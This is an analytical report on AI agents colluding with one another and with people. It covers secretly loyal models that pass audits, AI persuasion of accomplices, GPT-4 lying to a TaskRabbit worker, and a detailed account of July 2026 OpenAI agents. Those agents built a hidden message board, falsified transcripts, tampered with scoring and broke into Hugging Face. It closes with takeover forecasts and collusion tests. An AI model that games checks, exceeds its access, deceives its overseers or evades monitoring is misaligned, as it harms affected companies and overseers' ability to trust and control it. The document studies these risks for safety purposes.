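In a plan led by a human, agents carry out one person's aim and hide it from everyone else. They don't need to find or persuade anybody, but they have to act for that person when it matters and behave normally when anyone examines them. In other plans, an agent recruits an accomplice who knows the aim. The agent has to pick a likely person, win them over and keep them loyal, although they could go to the authorities at any time. An agent can also use an unwitting helper, who carries out one step without knowing its purpose. The agent then needs a step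 that looks innocent by itself and a believable answer if the helper asks questions. The helper is not a party to the joint plan because their action doesn't depend on what the others do, as when a courier delivers a package just for the fee.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. This definition comes from *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), which calls that actor the principal. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had argued a year earlier, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), that such loyalties could help a small group seize a country. Their argument has four main premises:

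1. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do their jobs would remove this check.
2. Someone with enough access to a company's training process could make its models loyal to them.
3. The models could hide this loyalty from tests and pass it on to the models they help to train.
4. Governments and armed forces would deploy the models, which would give them the means to act.

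One objection to the first premise is that a leader who replaces human accomplices with AI has to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper points out that such a leader cannot easily use people to control the AI systems, so misaligned systems could take power for themselves. This makes a coup less attractive to a leader who understands the risk, but it doesn't make the coup any safer for other people.

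The main objection to the second premise is that training often teaches a model something other than what the trainer intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of an attacker who trains a model to favour one dictator but gets one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which people would notice. A commenter in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* adds that instilling a goal may take much more data than attaching a fixed response to a fixed trigger.

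Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) tested whether this kind of training works. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model was trained to encourage the user to act on them. Otherwise, it was trained to behave like an ordinary assistant. In new conversations, the models showed this loyalty about 70% of the time when they were supposed to. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked such views, and at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

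The experiment also partly supports both objections. Training the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, while training a model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence took fewer than 900 examples. A version with simpler training also favoured other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly politicians similar to the intended beneficiary. More careful training almost eliminated this problem, so an attacker can apparently overcome it for a narrow loyalty.

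But the coup argument requires a broad loyalty, meaning that the model would judge for itself when and how to help its principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce one. The Qwen models responded to a type of conversation, and there is no evidence that they had a plan.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

The third premise, that models could hide a loyalty, has the most experimental support. Lamerton and Roger audited their models with five sets of prompts, some of which asked directly about hidden loyalties. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, none of about 3,000 answers revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would activate it. An automated auditor that held whole conversations could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either. When the auditor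 knew the politician's name, direct questions worked best, revealing the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an auditor can check each person a model might be secretly loyal to, since only about 25 people are high-priority suspects, or up to about 2,000 if every insider with access to training counts. The auditor also has to guess what activates the loyalty. With 25 suspects, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit takes 50,000 conversations, which a large developer could probably afford. With 2,000 suspects, it takes four million. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. They also found that ordinary models sometimes give answers that seem loyal when the prompts are extreme, so the auditor needs to compare the answers for different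 suspects.

Checking the training data worked better. When one-eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave its highest concern rating to 7 of 100 sampled conversations, 5 of which came from that eighth. When the harmful share was about 3%, it gave that rating to three conversations, one of them correctly. Even one correct flag could start an investigation. However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that innocuous-looking data can pass on traits, and that an insider with access to training could also compromise the monitor.

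Auditors with access to a model's activations may do better. *LoyalLens*, a hackathon project, reports using activations to distinguish a loyal model from an ordinary one where questioning failed. This is weak evidence because the project had a closely matched ordinary model for comparison, which an auditor may not have.

A model that knows its principal's plan may also face long questioning. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model kept a secret only about 15% of the time after an investigator had questioned it for 100 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did better. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which describes training agents to protect the interests of the party they act for, suggests that guarding information and resisting manipulation are separate problems, so an agent that never volunteers a secret may still give it up to a clever questioner.

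Drexler proposes having unrelated models check one another, which would weaken the fourth premise if governments bought from several developers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one principal is unlikely to have compromised all the developers, but also predicts that one company will probably pull ahead, leaving no peer to check its models.

In the closest real case, users found in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, which has to be deliberate, but users would have had trouble telling the difference.

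### Persuading a recruit

An agent that leads a plan may need to persuade someone to join. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, who argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. None of the 275 human persuaders tested in the paper's first two studies was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems.

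The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving people more information about the issue helped change their opinions but did not help get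 them to sign. The models mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures they gained came mainly from people who already supported it.

An agent looking for an accomplice should therefore have more success with a sympathiser than with someone it has to convert. It would have to identify sympathisers from limited evidence. These experiments did not test this ability because the researchers chose whom the models spoke to.

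### Why one yes is not enough

An accomplice may have to break the law repeatedly over weeks or months and keep it secret. No experiment described here involved a request like that. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the actions in the petition study demanded relatively little of people.

The effects of a single conversation also fade. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. In a separate part of that study, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

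An agent could keep talking to its accomplice, which the researchers did not do. This might keep the person committed, but each conversation also gives them another chance to have doubts and another transcript to save. Even an accomplice who has a 90% chance of agreeing to each request has only a 35% chance of agreeing to ten in a row, if the decisions are independent.

Like an agent, a person who refuses to join may still report the approach. Suppose that an agent approaches people one at a time, that each agrees with probability s, and that each person who refuses reports the approach with probability r. If any report ends the plan, the chance of recruiting someone first is

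P(recruit before a report) = s / [s + (1 − s)r].

If 20% of the people approached agree and a quarter of those who refuse report it, the chance of recruiting someone before being reported is 50%. If only 5% agree, it falls to about 17%. The 20% agreement rate is probably too high, since AI increased the share of people who signed harmless petitions by roughly 20 percentage points. Someone who agrees can still report the plan later, so the leak model for groups of agents also applies to human members.

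### People who don't know what they are part of

An agent can avoid much of this risk by not telling the person the plan's aim. A helper who doesn't know the plan can't reveal it, though they can report a strange request. But unlike an accomplice, they can't fix the plan when something goes wrong.

The best-known example is a safety test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test shows that a model could invent a cover story when it needed one, but not that it could plan and run such an operation alone, because researchers had set up the task and helped it act online.

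Changing someone's beliefs without their noticing appears to be much harder than paying them to do a task. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

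Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who saw the chatbot's arguments, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations.

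The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it. An agent that pushed harder might have more influence, but people would be more likely to detect it.

These results may not apply to an agent that wants a particular person to do a specific thing. The chatbot had to wait for its users to raise a suitable topic, while an agent that works with an engineer every day could choose when to raise a subject itself. The experiment also measured political opinions rather than practical decisions, such as whether to approve a file. The July 2026 case does not show whether agents can influence a particular person's decisions, because the OpenAI agents vetoed a proposal to email a dataset owner.

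### People who carry messages between chatbots

People can connect instances that have no channel of their own by copying text from one chat into another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described people who did this for chatbot personas, characters that a model takes on over a long conversation. Users posted texts that their personas had written. Some of these texts, which Lopez called "seeds" and "spores", were meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot.

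Lopez observed these texts in public posts. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, credits Lopez with working through a year of such material but disputes two of the essay's claims. The posts are good evidence that people carried text between chatbots and that many were strongly attached to the chatbots' personas. They can't show how common this was, because people who lost interest would have had little reason to post.

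Lopez infers that the personas were using people to spread, and that many users acted for them partly out of an inflated sense of importance, which the AI had encouraged. A simpler explanation is that one model gives similar answers to similar prompts, and that users share the texts they like. The personas would then spread as popular stories do, and the users might be the only ones with a plan. Lopez replies that whether people consent has no bearing on whether the personas behave like parasites. This may be right about their spread, but which explanation is correct still matters for joint plans, because a text can spread without its author expecting anything of its readers.

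Later essays develop the comparison with parasites. *Persona Parasitology* considers what biology would predict about the personas and acknowledges that the analogy has important limits. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* extends the term to any AI system that uses people merely as a means to its goals, and compares those people to ants controlled by a fungus. Its argument is about what to call such systems and is not evidence that any exist.

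A tester could look for a joint plan by telling a persona that nobody will pass its message on. If the persona then writes differently, it was relying on a person to deliver the message. Human carriers matter to developers even if no persona has ever had a plan, because developers can separate two agents' machines but cannot stop a user from copying text from one agent to the other.

### Human and AI partners compared

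A human partner has more to lose than an AI partner. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a human insider who tampers with an AI system can face criminal prosecution, while a misaligned AI can face retraining, modification or decommissioning.

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An agent has little evidence about the person and usually one chance to ask | A copy of the same model is fairly predictable, but other models are less so |
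| Speed | Takes minutes or days to reply, and has to sleep | Replies in seconds and can work without a break |
| Memory | Remembers the plan after an instance ends | Depends on its context and files, which overseers can read or erase |
| Legal exposure | Dismissal and prosecution | None of its own, though it may face retraining or shutdown |
| Likelihood of informing | Unknown when the recruiter is an AI | Varies between models, but copies tend to act alike |

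It is harder for an agent to judge whether it can trust a human recruit than for a person to judge whether they can trust the agents they lead. The person can run a model through the same situation a thousand times before relying on it, but an agent can't test a human recruit this way. The recruit may also be a tester playing a part.

The threat of prosecution should make people less likely to join a covert plan, and it gives those who have joined a reason to confess if they expect lenient treatment. It can also keep them quiet, because reporting the plan means admitting their own part in it. AI agents can't be prosecuted, so a developer that wants them to report a plan has to rely on training and whatever rewards they respond to.

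The greatest advantage of a human partner is that the person can remember the plan. An agent that can't safely leave notes for its successor could have the person explain the plan to each new instance. Those messages would be in the developer's logs, but the developer would have to recognise the plan in them. If the developer erased the agents' files and retrained the model, the person would still know the plan and could try again with another developer's model. However, the person could also testify about the plan years later.

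## The OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents working together against their instructions happened in July 2026, without human direction. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, Wijk and colleagues published an independent investigation they had carried out on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI published its own technical report.

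### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and offline.

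ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the stated vulnerability, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of them could install software from the same package repository, a server OpenAI ran so that agents would not need the internet. Agents had already misused this server during training. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. By late May, agents were exchanging notes regularly and had used the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents that were using the server as a message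 board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The agents' traffic brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

### From one request to 700 attackers

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, one of them started what became the main board. It left a message asking for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible and noticing traces of other agents on the server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

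Within an hour, an agent suggested how to work out the flag for any task from public information, and another later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could then have passed by submitting their flags, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had used the right vulnerability. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check this from the record of their actions. They spent the next few days trying to get past the check they expected, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this did not improve their scores.

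The mistake also affected what agents were willing to risk. An agent that had already seen its flag expected to be disqualified when the scorer found the flag in the record. The agents called this being "poisoned", and many poisoned agents thought they had little left to lose.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then organised hundreds of agents to replace the targets with easier ones, falsify the record of the agents' actions, and tamper with the scoring. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

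These projects partly succeeded. Agents built easier versions of many targets but never got the test to use them. They also learned part of the command that starts the scorer. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had put false entries in about 7% of them. These entries were all small, obvious trials, and there was no sign that any agent had removed earlier entries.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On July 9, the founder came across a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, an agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on July 11, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. When a second agent confirmed the result, others began leaving their projects to join in, and hundreds had joined by midday. That afternoon, an agent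 called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several groups of servers.

More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. This count includes only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could give several reasons.

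| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or take a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

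Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI found out because other agents had broken into its own systems. On July 19, an alert led its staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained control of the package repository using material the earlier agents had left there. The next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on July 21 it disclosed the incident publicly.

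### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and chain of thought, and a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more, so the transcripts appear to cover nearly every agent that posted.

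Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, did most of the reading. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to point out plainly deceptive conduct. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. The investigators caught other mistakes, expect that more remain, and cannot rule out that the model misled them. The figure of about 700 attackers and the reasons in the table are estimates because they come from the model's classifications.

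OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which ended on July 13 and left out the later attack on its own systems. It also removed some details to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say none of these details was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts limits the conclusions more than any of this. It found most of them by searching for agents that had come into contact with the board, and the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion. An agent that accepted that its task was impossible and stopped would appear in neither group. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", about 6% of them came into contact with the board. The 90% that joined the attack had already spent hours cooperating with strangers, which was against the rules. Nobody has published what a random sample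 of agents with impossible tasks did, which would show how often agents began cooperating in this way.

### How the agents organised themselves

The agents developed working rules within days. Each project had an "owner". An agent could post a "hold" to make others wait, or announce a plan and invite a "veto". In one case, a team had put a file on the server as an easier target and made a single agent responsible for it. The file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the one-owner rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later came back, thanked the teammate, and let it stay in charge of the file.

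Other agents followed these rules only in form. One announced a risky step but allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to respond. During the attack on Hugging Face, many agents obeyed when JAN183411 asked them to wait, but another group of workers kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

New conventions spread by imitation. The board's main page soon became too long to read, so an agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, and this time others copied it. Agents began signing messages cryptographically on July 13, after one had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. The signatures let readers check who had written a message, though one reader acted on a signature without checking it.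 At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages.

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, to find out whether the test would load an easier target, an agent had to bring down its real target, which it could not restore. The successor appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that its gut was against wasting its remaining budget but that fairness favoured going ahead, and it seems to have done so.

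A different volunteer tried to force its machine to restart and was not heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning on the board against repeating the test. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves also had limits. The agent that had thought of a way to gather information about the scorer prepared to use it at the end of its own run. It then estimated the risk to its task at above 10% and the chance of any benefit at below 5%, and removed what it had prepared minutes before submitting.

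The agents spread bad information as easily as good information. Several set off false alarms during their own tests and had to apologise to the board. Another saw two waves of machine restarts, predicted a third from the interval between them, and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The next wave came much later than the agent had predicted.

### The case measured against each ability

The founder found partners with a single message. It did not need to judge whom to trust, because it posted an open request and most readers were copies of the same model with the same problem. The copies also tended to have the same ideas. For example, other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. Readers often understood messages so terse that the investigators could barely follow them. However, recruitment was easy in this setting because no reader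 reported the request to a human, so this case is weak evidence of whether an agent could identify safe partners in a group that contained informers.

The agents reached agreement by writing to one another and following precedent, so the incident hardly tested their ability to coordinate without talking. It is good evidence that some of their plans were joint, because an agent that ruins its own task to produce information it will never be able to use must be relying on others to read and apply it. The evidence is weaker for many of the 700 attackers. Nearly all of them hoped to learn something useful for their own tasks, and only 21 of the 100 in the table mentioned helping the group. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. That agent could have been relying on a shared plan or simply copying its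 peers.

The agents were more trustworthy than self-interest predicts. Several kept their promises at the very end of their runs, when the logic of cartels predicts that they would break them, and the investigators saw no agents free-riding on the others' work. Explicit trades of one favour for another were rare. This behaviour fits a shared disposition to help much better than it fits bargaining. But the agents often had little to lose by helping, since a poisoned agent believed that it had already failed. Some agents also seem to have been obeying orders. One volunteer, acting more like a subordinate than a partner, reasoned that it should "obey the collective".

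Division of labour was the group's greatest strength. Hundreds of agents split up several difficult problems, and the handover from the founder to its successor shows that a project could continue without the instance that began it. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In the period covered by the investigators' data, the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer.

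The group was much worse at secrecy. Agents reasoned very often about evading automated checks, both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, but only rarely and weakly about evading humans. In the clearest examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. They wrote their plans on the board and in their chains of thought, and a search for attempts to disguise that reasoning found none. They therefore hid their plan from the scorer but hardly at all from OpenAI's staff.

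The agents also misjudged what their overseers could see. They feared a nonexistent check of their actions, and some assumed that nobody would read their reasoning, but investigators later read it at length. The board survived because people at OpenAI who came across parts of it, in May and again in June, did not recognise what they had found, not because the agents were skilled at hiding it.

The falsified records are a reason for caution because, although the agents made them to fool the scorer, they appeared in the same transcripts that human investigators relied on. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs.

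The search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the conduct in some other way, and none that tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another observed that it had no user to notify. Others raised their concerns on the board itself, as if it were the proper authority. Even an agent that called the attack malicious and refused to join did not report it. For the leak model, this means that the agents stayed silent partly because they had no obvious way to reach a person, though none of those that noticed this looked for a way.

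Humans played almost no part in the plan. A few dataset owners approved requests for access, presumably without knowing who was asking. One agent wanted to email an owner directly and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agents' scruples affected what they did, but very unevenly, since they were working from a machine they had broken into.

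### How OpenAI explains the behaviour

OpenAI believes the agents communicated because they had learned from permitted teamwork that collaboration helps, and applied that lesson where it was not allowed. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. When its staff reviewed past training runs, they found rare cases in which agents improvised a channel even though the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent left a note on a shared system, as a reminder to itself or as a test, and another agent found it, inferred that it was not alone, and replied.

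In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level. But training reinforced the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, and it rose sharply. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, so its instances may have entered the July test disposed to look for one another. If so, they would have needed much less ingenuity to find partners than a group with no such history.

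This account is plausible, but it rests on a review of old transcripts. OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without the teamwork exercises to see whether the improvised channels disappear. The causes in training were outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work.

The evidence on task difficulty is stronger. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

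(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. Some agents had far larger allowances than any customer can buy. More reasoning may make a model more prone to break rules when it is stuck, or it may give the model more time to find the board by chance. OpenAI's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for a developer who plans to let agents run longer, because closing the channel would solve most of the problem only in the second case.

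After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This is encouraging because it suggests that fairly ordinary measures can change what agents tend to do, although they don't change what agents are capable of.

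### The message board on a German wiki

On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found that agents had been using DseWiki, an old German programming site, to talk to one another. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports about 18,000 posts over six weeks under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves, though one agent may have used several names. The activity went back to mid-May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

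OpenAI had given these agents research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. They used the wiki to share answers. Some posts discussed how to get around the agents' restrictions or impersonate the site's moderators. The wiki was public, whereas the board in the Hugging Face case was on OpenAI's internal server.

Other people soon found agent activity on more websites, including 12 reported by Fortune (2026). According to Fortune, researchers believed the newly found agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because the new group already had permission to use the web. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for more sites. OpenAI has not confirmed many of these finds.

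OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the company's full reply, which confirms that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI did not disclose this separately because it regarded it as similar to misalignment already described in its publications. The company said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such incidents and promised a framework.

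Models from outside OpenAI have also done this. The law firm Steptoe cites cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents in separate runs shared messages through a public code repository. Most of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### An outlier or a step towards takeover

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goals. If this is right, removing any one of the three should prevent a repeat.

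Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, reached a far more alarming conclusion in a personal post that Platformer covered. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra thinks the July incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. These agents could then compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to those models, the group could gain control of the company, and governments might by then depend on its systems too.

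The word "rare" does not fit the other cases well. Agents improvised channels in May, in June and twice on July 8. They did so on public websites during an unrelated task, and agents from a rival developer did the same in someone else's test. OpenAI's three conditions are not unusual either. Difficult tests often contain broken tasks, developers want agents that persist, and companies increasingly run many agents at once. It would be fairer to say that agents with hard tasks and a shared place to write will often start to cooperate, and that a large attack on an outside company has so far happened once.

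OpenAI's position is also less dismissive than this phrase suggests. In its summary, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities. The phrase and the warning are compatible if the phrase is about how often agents will behave like this and the warning is about what they can do.

Cotra's claim about the growth in scale and cooperation is well supported. Her estimate of "halfway" is harder to assess, because nobody can measure the distance between cheating on a test and taking over a company. Her forecast also depends on agents being able to hide from people, which these agents did not demonstrate. She grants that they were not trying hard to be sneaky, and argues that they could easily have hidden if they had aimed to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The falsified records give this some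 support, since they show that agents could alter evidence that humans would read. But to hide a deployment for months, agents would need to know much more about how they are monitored, and would have to avoid the kind of outages and alerts that these agents caused. The July agents left their plans in plain English and never discovered that the check they feared did not exist. We can't tell from their transcripts whether they were unable to keep their plans secret or weren't trying to.

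## How tests measure the ability to collude

Tests can control agents' goals and opportunities. Nobody controlled these in the July incident, so its transcripts can't show what the OpenAI agents were able to hide. Some tests measure individual skills that collusion requires, such as agreeing on an action without talking. Others put a group of agents in a setting where collusion would benefit them and measure what the group does.

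Tests of single skills are easy to run and repeat, and when a model fails, they show which skill it lacks. They don't show whether agents can combine the skills. Suppose a plan requires five skills and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model succeeds at all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If all five skills fail in the same situations, it succeeds at all five 90% of the time. Groups can also behave in ways that their members don't, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Group tests capture these effects, but they make it harder to tell why a group failed.

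### The 2024 ladder of skills

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) set out the framework that later tests start from. In it, several agents pursue their own objectives over shared channels while a monitor watches. The monitor may see only the messages, or it may also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate its behavior. It may be passive, or it may rewrite messages and alter the agents. A result against one kind of monitor is weak evidence about the others.

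One way to model agents' incentive to collude in secret is to give each agent the objective J = g + h, where g is its success at its main goal and h reflects conditions on how it may succeed, such as not committing fraud. Collusion raises g whether or not anyone notices, but h falls only if the monitor catches the agents. If collusion adds 10 to g and getting caught lowers h by 15, then secret collusion raises J by 10 compared with honest work, while open collusion, which the monitor catches, lowers it by 5.

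Motwani and colleagues rank the three options in this order, but their stated conditions don't guarantee that honest work beats open collusion, which also requires the penalty for getting caught to exceed the gain. If the penalty is only 5, open collusion is worth 5, and even agents that are very bad at hiding it will still collude. The penalty must therefore be large enough for a group test to reveal whether agents can keep a secret.

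The framework then lists the skills that hidden communication requires and tests each separately. These were GPT-4's results:

| What GPT-4 had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the same whole number as a copy of itself | about 50% |
| Settle on the same simple code as a copy, without discussion | about 56% |
| Settle on the same complex code | about 16% |
| Write matching software for a code | about 22% |
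| Encode and decode text under two well-known codes | 92% and 54% |
| Encrypt text without tools | failed |
| Encrypt text with a tool for running programs | succeeded |
| Coordinate with a partner without an overseer noticing | about 26% |

The last row is already a small group test. If a single detection ended the plan, a pair with a 26% success rate would get through four such exchanges in a row about 0.5% of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time lacked the more advanced skills, and that monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the risk. They also tested five older or smaller models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. Scores rose with model size, sometimes in large jumps, so they recommended continuing to test.

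Later studies have tested newer models on individual skills from the 2024 list, with mixed results in the matching games and in Dineen and colleagues' test of passing on confidential information. Kaushik and colleagues tested a skill that the list left out, finding a partner to collude with. Agents did this in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of the exchanges. In the encryption rows, the result with tools is now the relevant one, because current agents usually have a terminal.

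### How Colosseum scores a coalition

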